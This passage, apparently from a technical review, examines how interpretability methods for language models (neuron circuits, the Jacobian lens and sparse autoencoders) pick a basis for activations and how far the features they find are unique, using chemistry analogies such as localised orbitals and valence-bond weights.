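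A circuit's size depends on the method used to find it as well as on the basis. The researchers first ranked neurons by importance using integrated gradients, which averages a neuron's effect on the output over a series of small steps. With this method, SAEs with eight times as many dictionary vectors as the stream has dimensions still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. The researchers then switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it traces effects backwards. They still ran all tests on the original model. With RelP, neurons did as well as the SAEs, and about 200 of them, counting a neuron again for each token where it matters, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. A better search method may therefore make either basis look more readable.

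A second experiment tested whether people can make sense of the neurons. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The descriptions came from earlier work, which had a language model write 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model, using learned dictionaries.

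Multiplying the activations of one group of neurons by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer, even though its neurons had meaningful descriptions. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" was described as "words ending in 'un'", which would be hard to connect with Austin without the circuit. Changing a single neuron for saying a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

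Neurons are exact parts of the model, whereas an SAE leaves a reconstruction error that may include something important. But the neuron basis hides any property that is spread over many neurons, and 257 neurons for one short question are still too many for most people to follow. Arora and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for better ways to group neurons. The residual stream and the attention heads have no neurons, so this reference gives little guidance on which of their directions are readable.

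### Inputs as the reference

Network Dissection, varimax and ICA all use inputs as the reference, but only Network Dissection needs labels. The labels make each match easy to describe but limit the search to concepts that someone thought to label. Bau and colleagues note that a neuron for a concept missing from their data set would score badly, however clear its meaning. With varimax and ICA, a person has to work out what each axis means.

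The choice of inputs also affects the result. If every French text in the data set is a recipe, no statistical criterion can separate French from cooking. A property that appears in one text in a million contributes almost nothing to an average over inputs, even if it matters a great deal when it appears. Inputs also don't show how the network uses a direction, since a property may vary strongly across texts and produce a very clear axis that later layers don't use.

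### The next layer as the reference

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a readable description should leave out everything that makes no difference to the computation. Suppose two coordinates are equal for every input in the data, and the next layer multiplies them by weights of 6 and −5. Both connections look strong, but together they have the same effect as a single weight of 1. Weights of 1,000 and −999 would give the same result. The network has two parameters here, but the function it computes on these inputs depends only on their sum.

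A network's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that matter. In the simplest case, it is the total number of parameters minus the number of independent ways to change them without changing the network's behaviour. One conjecture is that a description free of all such redundancy would have exactly this number of parameters. When the redundancy is only approximate, the count depends on how large a change in behaviour one chooses to ignore.

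Redundancy can also come from the later layers. If no later activation depends on some direction, the weights that write to it can change without affecting those activations. We can find such directions with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each later activation changes with each coordinate in the current layer. Bushnaq and colleagues introduce the interaction basis, which uses both activations and Jacobians so that neither kind of redundancy affects the description.

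The next layer can single out directions even in a Gaussian cloud. Suppose that the activations have two coordinates and are already white, and that the next layer responds with strength 3 to the direction u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and with strength 1 to u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). The matrix JᵀJ then has these entries:

| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| e₂ | 3.84 | 6.12 |

Diagonalising the matrix recovers u₁ and u₂, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. If the two strengths were equal, the matrix would be a multiple of the identity, and every rotation would again be equally good.

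A companion paper from the same group, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested a version of this method that drops unimportant directions and aligns the rest with the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. In a network trained on modular addition and in an image classifier, the resulting features interacted more sparsely than principal components. But in language models, the method did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability.

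The comparison with chemistry suggests one possible reason. A basis that diagonalises a matrix such as JᵀJ is more like the canonical orbitals, which diagonalise the Fock operator, than like localised ones. The canonical orbitals of methane have definite energies but spread over all four bonds. Directions with definite strengths of influence on the next layer could likewise spread over many concepts, because diagonalisation doesn't require each coordinate to be active on only a few inputs. Such a basis shows which directions the next layer depends on, but a person may not be able to name what each one represents.

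### The output vocabulary as the reference

A language model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can output, which are words and word pieces that people can already read. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses this vocabulary to label directions inside its Claude models. Most of the experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

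The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in the residual stream h at one layer affects the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over positions and 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each layer. The model's own output matrix W then converts the result into a score for every token, so that, apart from a normalisation step,

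scores = W J h

Each row of WJ is a direction associated with one token. If a rotation changes h to Qh, J changes to JQᵀ and the scores stay the same, so the labels do not depend on the coordinates of the stream. Averaging over many texts is meant to find which tokens a direction generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one context.

The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

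There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors are not a basis in the strict sense, and each activation has many possible decompositions. The study looks for one that uses only a few vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights, and calls the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. The J-space component of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variance, so it describes them poorly by the usual standard of reconstruction.

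It does much better under intervention. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they replaced the concept in its activations with another from the same category. They also took vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, rescaling all the changes to the same size:

| What they swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five answers |
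|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder contained about 93% of the concept vector's variance, so the part with more variance had less effect on the answer. This partly follows from the definition, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on output. It is less obvious that the same vectors should also serve in intermediate steps of reasoning. Swapping the vector for France with another country's, for example, can change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

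Other uses of the same information bypass the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name its language or a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping the vector for Spanish with the one for French changed these answers, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the most active lens vectors reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. The vocabulary makes a model's unspoken intermediate conclusions readable but doesn't show much of its routine processing.

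Reading activations as single tokens also hides concepts that have no single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. It is unclear whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what they contain.

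The study also applied one random rotation to all the lens vectors, then looked for attention heads that pass vectors from one token to another with their identity intact. The best heads for the real lens vectors did this much better than the best heads for the rotated ones. The rotation kept every length and angle between the vectors, so the difference must come from how the model's weights treat the original directions.

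In the middle layers, the next layer of neurons also amplified the lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, but hardly amplified the directions in which single neurons write. Neurons can still be good units for tracing a computation, as they were in Llama, because a circuit may depend on the combined output of several of them. In the earlier middle layers, some of an SAE's dictionary vectors were amplified even more strongly than the lens vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes this as a sign that directions tied to single tokens only approximate the ones the model uses, and that a learned dictionary may sometimes come closer.

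## Sparse dictionaries and their non-uniqueness

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model probably represents many more properties of a text. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* set out in 2022, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. If so, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because rotations preserve the angles between features.

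Because the directions overlap, measuring a feature's strength with an inner product also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, so k other features with a strength of 1 add an error of about √(k/n). For n = 4,096, the error is about 0.1 with 40 other active features, but with 4,096 it is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This suggests looking for the features by searching for a large set of directions that can rebuild each activation using only a few at a time.

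### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder reads an activation x and assigns a strength to each dictionary vector, and the decoder adds up the dictionary vectors in those proportions:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here f is the code, the list of strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The SAE learns the matrix W, the constant vectors b and c, and the dictionary vectors d₁, d₂ and so on. Training lowers the average of

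|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Researchers keep every dictionary vector at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the strengths, without making the code any sparser (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). The penalty also makes the active strengths too small. If x is exactly 3d₁, a strength of f gives a loss of (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2 instead of 3.

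TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage because they have no L1 penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. They usually need an extra loss term to revive dictionary vectors that have become inactive. The BatchTopK variant keeps an average of k strengths per activation across a batch, and the JumpReLU variant learns a separate threshold for each dictionary vector.

### Differences from localised orbitals

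Localisation turns N occupied orbitals into N others. The new orbitals are still perpendicular, reproduce the determinant exactly, and depend only on the wavefunction and the chosen criterion. None of this is true of an SAE. Its dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many vectors as the space has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Its reconstruction is also inexact. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on the language model GPT-2. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 dictionary vectors to 1.14 with 98,304, and it was still falling at the largest size.

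The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million, so it was a poor guide to whether more data would still change the features.

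The dictionary also depends on which activations are sampled. Random samples gave better reconstructions, while samples chosen to be far apart usually gave features that were easier to describe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, however large the sample.

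### Three vectors in a plane

Take the dictionary d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) has two exact codes with two active vectors each:

| Code for (2, 1) | Strengths of d₁, d₂, d₃ | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ + d₂ | 2, 1, 0 | 3 |
| d₁ + √2 d₃ | 1, 0, 1.41 | 2.41 |

Both codes reconstruct (2, 1) exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the second. Codes that use all three vectors lie between these two. The combination 2√2 d₃ − d₂ also gives (2, 1), but a ReLU rules out negative strengths. With λ = 0.2, the lowest loss is at strengths of 0.94 for d₁ and 1.36 for d₃, which give (1.90, 0.96) instead of (2, 1). A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no penalty, so both exact codes have the same loss, and its encoder determines which one it produces.

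The lower penalty is not evidence that the network uses d₃. Suppose d₁ stands for blue and d₂ for square. A blue square is then at (1, 1), which d₃ can rebuild alone with a strength of 1.41, while d₁ and d₂ need strengths totalling 2. The penalty therefore favours a separate vector for blue squares even if the network handles colour and shape independently. Leask and colleagues give a larger example with three colours and three shapes. Each object takes two active vectors from a dictionary of the six colours and shapes, but only one from a dictionary of the nine combinations. Enlarging an SAE can therefore replace simple features with compound ones.

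Overlap also makes codes harder to compute. In a perpendicular basis, a vector's coordinates are its inner products with the basis vectors. Here the inner products of (2, 1) with the three vectors are 2, 1 and 2.12. Using the two largest as strengths gives 2d₁ + 2.12d₃ = (3.5, 1.5), far from (2, 1). The encoder has to correct for the overlap, but with one matrix and a simple cut-off it can generally do so only approximately.

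### When a code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical condition for uniqueness, which is that the spark is greater than 2m. No activation then has two different exact codes with at most m active vectors each. If it did, the difference between the codes would be a combination of at most 2m vectors that adds up to zero, so those vectors would be linearly dependent, which a spark above 2m rules out.

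In the example, no two vectors are parallel, but d₁ + d₂ − √2 d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active vector are unique because 3 is greater than 2. Uniqueness with two active vectors would require a spark greater than 4, and it fails here, as the two codes for (2, 1) show.

No larger dictionary in a plane can do better, because any three vectors there are dependent. In n dimensions the spark can be as high as n + 1, and random vectors almost always reach this limit. With that spark, exact codes in 768 dimensions would be unique if they had up to 384 active vectors, far more than SAEs normally use. So having more vectors than dimensions does not by itself make the codes ambiguous.

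Real reconstructions are inexact, however, and nearly dependent vectors allow very different codes to give almost the same reconstruction. The spark measures only exact dependence, so near dependence calls for a second measure, the coherence μ, which is the largest cosine between any two dictionary vectors, ignoring signs. Codes with m active vectors are unique if (2m − 1)μ is less than 1. In the example μ is 0.71, so this again guarantees uniqueness only for m = 1. Wang and colleagues print the condition with m − 1 instead of 2m − 1, which can't be right, because the example satisfies that version for m = 2.

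Coherence considers only pairs of vectors. The restricted isometry property considers larger groups. It requires that

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every z with up to a given number of non-zero entries, where Dz is the sum of the dictionary vectors with the strengths in z. A rotation preserves all lengths, so its δ is 0. Suppose the property holds for the difference between two codes, and that each code rebuilds the activation to within a distance ε. The codes can then differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). In the three-vector example, z = (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 but Dz is zero, so δ is at least 1 and there is no limit on the difference.

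These conditions assume a known dictionary, but an SAE has to find the dictionary as well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that two dictionaries must be the same, except for the order and scale of their vectors, if both give unique codes with k active vectors and both reconstruct a suitable set of data exactly. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards these conditions. But the theorem's data set contains k times the square of the number of ways to choose k vectors from the dictionary, which is 940,800 examples for 16 vectors with k = 3, and more than 10¹⁹⁰ for 4,096 vectors with k = 40. Smaller sets may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for an SAE trained on a realistic amount of data with some remaining reconstruction error.

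### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A direct test is to train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights. Unlike McCann's comparison of separately trained networks, this keeps the network unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder's dictionary vectors and once using the corresponding rows of the encoder matrix. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

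By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 dictionary vectors shared only 30% of their features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, while two with 32,768 vectors shared 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The share of features without a counterpart falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in each SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and appeared to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words.

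Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 vectors on Pythia-160M. This is the average cosine between paired dictionary vectors, not the share of features that match. If 70% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the other 30% had 0.40, the average would also be 0.80. In their data, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The two studies also differ in layer, dictionary size and the role of the encoder, which Song and colleagues leave out of their measure. They also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each SAE design.

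The most frequent group of features matched better between runs than the rarest group, with average cosines of 0.96 and 0.51. Results on synthetic data suggest that dictionary size also matters. With 80 true features and 160 dictionary vectors, the SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because several dictionary vectors can fit the same true feature and different runs keep different ones. With 800 true features and 80 dictionary vectors, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model, so some mismatch is likely.

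Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and measured how often each dictionary vector reappeared in the other runs with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the vectors reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%. Raising the training data to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% unstable. Removing unstable vectors harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their lower frequency. Most of the unstable vectors responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words.

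SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different features for the same two reasons that searches for Wannier functions can give different results. Training may stop at a solution worse than the best one, or several solutions may be equally good. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss, which fits the first explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for the second. Although individual unstable vectors rarely reappeared, the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted for the unstable vectors of another. In a synthetic test, 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run but represented the plane with different vectors each time.

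This resembles the π orbitals of benzene, where the occupied space is fixed but the chosen criterion may not select a single set of orbitals within it. The comparison is looser for GPT-2, where the unstable vectors effectively occupied 59% to 65% of all dimensions, so subspaces of this size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

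It is unclear which SAE design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more stable. With about 60 active vectors, 81% of the L1 dictionary was stable, compared with 52% of the TopK dictionary, but the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Song and colleagues, however, rank TopK among the most consistent designs and standard L1 below it. Their results may differ because they tuned each design for consistency.

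### Incomplete and divisible dictionaries

If SAEs were converging on one true list of features, a larger dictionary should contain the features of a smaller one and add those that were missing. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, looking for what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. Chemists use "canonical" differently, and nobody claims that a molecule's canonical orbitals are its indivisible parts.

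The first method, stitching, moves dictionary vectors from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a vector lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the vector overlaps with similar ones already in the smaller SAE and has to replace them instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted vectors by whether their cosine similarity to the closest vector in the smaller SAE was above or below 0.7. Of the 1,536 vectors in one SAE, 657 had no close match among a smaller SAE's 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and not just coarser versions of larger ones.

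The second method trains an SAE on the dictionary of another SAE. This meta-SAE takes dictionary vectors as input instead of activations, and rebuilds each one from a smaller set of meta-vectors. Leask and colleagues used 2,304 meta-vectors for a dictionary of 49,152, with an average of four active at a time. A vector for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-vectors for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such meta-vectors, a language model picked the right dictionary vector from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

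Stitching gives the stronger result because it directly tests whether a vector improves the reconstruction. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the dictionary vectors, so the meta-vectors leave out much of what makes each vector specific. An Einstein vector might also share directions with "scientist" and "Germany" because the network computes it from them, or because similar texts activate all three. Still, the meta-vectors closely resemble the vectors of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the view that larger dictionaries partly recombine the contents of smaller ones, as in the example of colours and shapes.

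### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* with a construction much like the three-vector example. Their dictionary contains two perpendicular vectors and two more in the same plane. One encoder can use the first pair and another the second, with identical reconstructions. They prove only that such dictionaries exist, and their example is extreme because all the dictionary vectors lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are active vectors.

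They also prove that an SAE is close to identifiable in the following sense. Suppose two SAEs have a low reconstruction error and meet a restricted isometry condition that covers only combinations of vectors that occur in the data. Suppose also that the active vectors occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two always appear together. The two SAEs' dictionaries and codes must then nearly agree, except for order and sign, and the remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. While formalising the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that one of the original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

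The same paper makes three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative strengths, so one vector can represent both a property and its opposite. The second adds a penalty for breaking the restricted isometry condition. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that corrects its code over five steps. In the table, similarity is the average cosine between the paired dictionary vectors of two runs. Overlap is the number of vectors active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

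| Version | Synthetic data: error, similarity, overlap | Pythia-160M: error, similarity, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447, 0.61, 0.11 | 0.166, 0.81, 0.40 |
| Negative strengths | 0.318, 0.94, 0.49 | 0.177, 0.87, 0.63 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.318, 0.93, 0.49 | 0.179, 0.86, 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.148, 0.80, 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full design is almost perfectly stable. The plain TopK SAE was at a disadvantage there because the true codes included negative strengths, which it could not represent. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder has the lowest error but the least stable codes, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to training difficulties. Allowing negative strengths gives the most stable codes, with slightly higher error than TopK.

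An overlap of 0.40 means that roughly 23 of the 40 active vectors agree between two runs, and 0.63 means about 31. So even in the best case, two researchers who explained the same activation with separately trained SAEs would disagree on about a quarter of its active features. They could not infer this disagreement from the dictionaries' similarity of 0.87.

As another remedy, Wang and colleagues trained the dictionary vectors in a fixed order of importance. On synthetic data, this raised the average cosine with the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, it made the most important features more stable between runs, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than for the designs they compared it with.

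### Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

Unstable features can have convincing descriptions, so researchers need to know how well a method scores when there is little or nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised, and scored each feature by how well a written description predicted its activity. In many cases, especially with larger models, the results were close to those for trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise.

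A random network still passes on the structure of its input. Each token enters with the same embedding every time, and most tokens are rare, so the network's activations contain sparse features that an SAE can find. Heap and colleagues found that these features were simpler than those in trained models, usually responding to one token or a few. Features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers in trained models, but not in random ones. The SAE may therefore describe both kinds of network correctly, but we can't conclude from a good description score that training created the feature.

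Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They fixed an SAE's dictionary vectors at random values and trained the encoder to use them. This SAE still explained 58% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 85% for an ordinarily trained one. Another SAE with a fixed random dictionary matched the ordinary one, with an accuracy of 0.70, when single features were used to identify concepts such as a text's language or topic. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will fit almost any concept fairly well.

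The version whose vectors stayed within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starts came closer on other measures. It scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. But a vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, whereas a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. The fixed dictionary is therefore the fairer control, and it did worse on reconstruction and on editing, where it scored about 0.6.

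Tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, show more directly that SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can learn completely different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, whereas BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 even though it explained about two thirds of the variance.

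The controls show that common scores are weak evidence, but they do not show that SAEs find nothing. Stability appears to be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, far fewer features were stable, although SAEs trained on the random network could still get high description scores. But stability alone does not show that the network uses a feature. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing this with interventions that check whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. The review also recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, because other decompositions may reconstruct the activations equally well.

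### Valence-bond structures and their weights

Overlap also makes it unclear how much each vector contributes to a sum. In the code d₁ + √2 d₃ for (2, 1), the squared strengths are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but the squared length of the activation is 5. The remaining 2 comes from the overlap between d₁ and d₃ and can't be assigned to either alone. Chemists have long had this problem in valence-bond theory, whose structures also overlap.

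Square cyclobutadiene is a good example, because it also has too many structures. In the simplest valence-bond model, each of its four carbons has one π electron. The electrons can pair along the top and bottom of the square (Φ₁), along the left and right sides (Φ₂), or across the diagonals (Φ₃). But states of these four electrons with a total spin of zero form a space of only two dimensions, so the structures are three vectors in a plane. If orbitals on different carbons do not overlap, any two of these structures have an inner product of ½ or −½, and with suitable signs Φ₃ = Φ₁ − Φ₂. The model's ground state then has at least two descriptions:

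Ψ = (Φ₁ + Φ₂)/√3 = (2Φ₁ − Φ₃)/√3

To say how much of Ψ each structure makes up, chemists need a formula that deals with the overlap. Chirgwin and Coulson's formula from 1950 is the most common:

wᵢ = cᵢ² + Σ_(j ≠ i) cᵢcⱼSᵢⱼ

Here cᵢ is the coefficient of structure i and Sᵢⱼ is the inner product of structures i and j, so each cross term is split equally between two structures. Löwdin's formula first replaces the structures with the closest perpendicular set and then squares the new coefficients. Gallup and Norbeck's counts only the part of each structure that is perpendicular to all the others, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For cyclobutadiene they give:

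| Formula | Weights of Φ₁ and Φ₂ | Weights of Φ₁ and Φ₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Chirgwin–Coulson | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| Löwdin | 50%, 50% | 93%, 7% |
| Gallup–Norbeck | 50%, 50% | 80%, 20% |

The wavefunction is the same throughout the table, so whether cyclobutadiene is an equal mixture of two structures depends on which two structures one allows. With another pair, the numbers also depend on the formula used to calculate them.

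Chemists usually remove the first ambiguity with a rule that Georg Rumer introduced in 1932. They draw the atoms in a ring, connect the paired ones with lines, and keep only the structures in which no lines cross. This excludes Φ₃. For benzene, it reduces 15 possible pairings to five, which are linearly independent, so the coefficients are unique. Dictionary learning has no such rule for deciding which vectors to exclude. Chemists can also convert one set of structures exactly into another, because both describe the same wavefunction. Two SAEs usually miss different parts of an activation, so their codes can't be converted exactly.

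## Does the choice of basis change what the model has learned?

Two researchers who train SAEs on the same activations can get different features. Whether they disagree about what the network has learned depends on whether "learned" refers to its behaviour, the information in its activations, or the mechanism that computes its output.

### Behaviour, information and mechanism

A network's behaviour is the output it gives for each input. Two networks with the same average loss can behave differently because they may make different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare two versions f and g of a network by the average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over a data set. This average is zero only if the outputs match for every input in the set, though the versions could still differ on other inputs.

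Information is what someone could infer about the input from the activations. Mechanism is the parts and steps of the computation. For example, a network that compares two pairs of objects might first check whether each pair matches.

Two networks can behave identically even when their activations differ by more than a change of basis. Suppose two networks both output a + b + c by adding two hidden coordinates, which are (a + b, c) in the first network and (a, b + c) in the second. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same activation in the first network but different ones in the second, so no change of basis turns one set of activations into the other. If someone later retrains only the last layer, the second network can learn to output a alone, but the first cannot because its hidden layer has already combined a with b.

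A rotated copy of a single network is a much milder case. If engineers rotate a residual stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, this is what happens:

| Meaning of "learned" | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output for every input | Nothing |
| Information | Distances, angles, what a linear readout can recover | The values of single coordinates, how many are active |
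| Mechanism | The effect of any intervention that rotates along with the activations | The effect of switching off "coordinate 1", the number of coordinates in a circuit |

The last row is easy to check with the arrow from the first section. The activation (3, 4) and the weights (1, 2) give the output 11, and setting the first coordinate to zero lowers it to 8. In the basis of u₁ and u₂ the activation is (5, 0), and setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the output to 0, so this is a different intervention. To repeat the original one, a researcher has to subtract 3e₁, which is 3 × (0.6, −0.8) in the new coordinates. This leaves (3.2, 2.4), and the rotated weights (2.2, 0.4) again give 8.

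*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that if a simple model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a network, the same explanation works for a reparameterised version of the network once the interventions are translated. It adds that we can't infer from these correct predictions where in the network each variable of the simple model is.

### The argument that a basis is only a description

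The case for saying that a basis changes nothing goes roughly like this:

1. Rotating the activations and the weights together leaves the network's function unchanged.
2. What a network has learned is its function, or the mechanism that computes the function.
3. Neither of these depends on the coordinates in which someone writes them down.
4. Therefore the choice of basis is only a choice of description.

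Premise 1 holds for the residual stream but not for neuron layers. The argument hardly depends on it, though, because writing a neuron layer's activations in other coordinates doesn't change the network either, as long as the weights stay the same.

Premise 2 leaves out how a network would respond to more training. A rotated copy can diverge from the original when both continue to train with Adam, so anyone who counts that response as part of what the network has learned will reject the premise. Premise 3 holds as long as "mechanism" doesn't mean a list of numbered coordinates. The ReLUs act on the same particular directions whichever coordinates we use, so a good description in a rotated basis has to include those directions.

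Choosing a basis does not alter the network, but some bases can still describe it better than others, so our preference for one need not be only a matter of taste. The sparsity of the activations in their best basis is a property of the activations, just as the invariant part of the spread is a property of a molecule's or crystal's occupied space. No rotation makes a Gaussian cloud sparse, so if some rotation makes a network's activations sparse, we have learned something about the network.

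The argument also doesn't extend from rotations to SAEs. A rotation can be undone, so it may give an unhelpful description of the activations but not a false one. An SAE leaves out part of each activation and may combine or split what remains, which can make its description inaccurate. The claim that a network uses a particular dictionary vector therefore needs separate evidence.

### Searching for a variable in a rotated basis

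Some bases are also better than others for predicting the effects of interventions, which is the strongest reason to think that these bases are more than descriptions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first writes a simple algorithm with named intermediate values, or causal variables, and guesses that some subspace of the activations plays the role of each variable.

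The test of this guess is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces part of the activation with the same part from another input, the source. If that part represents the variable, the output should be what the algorithm gives when the variable takes its value from the source. The share of cases in which this happens is the interchange intervention accuracy. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

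h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

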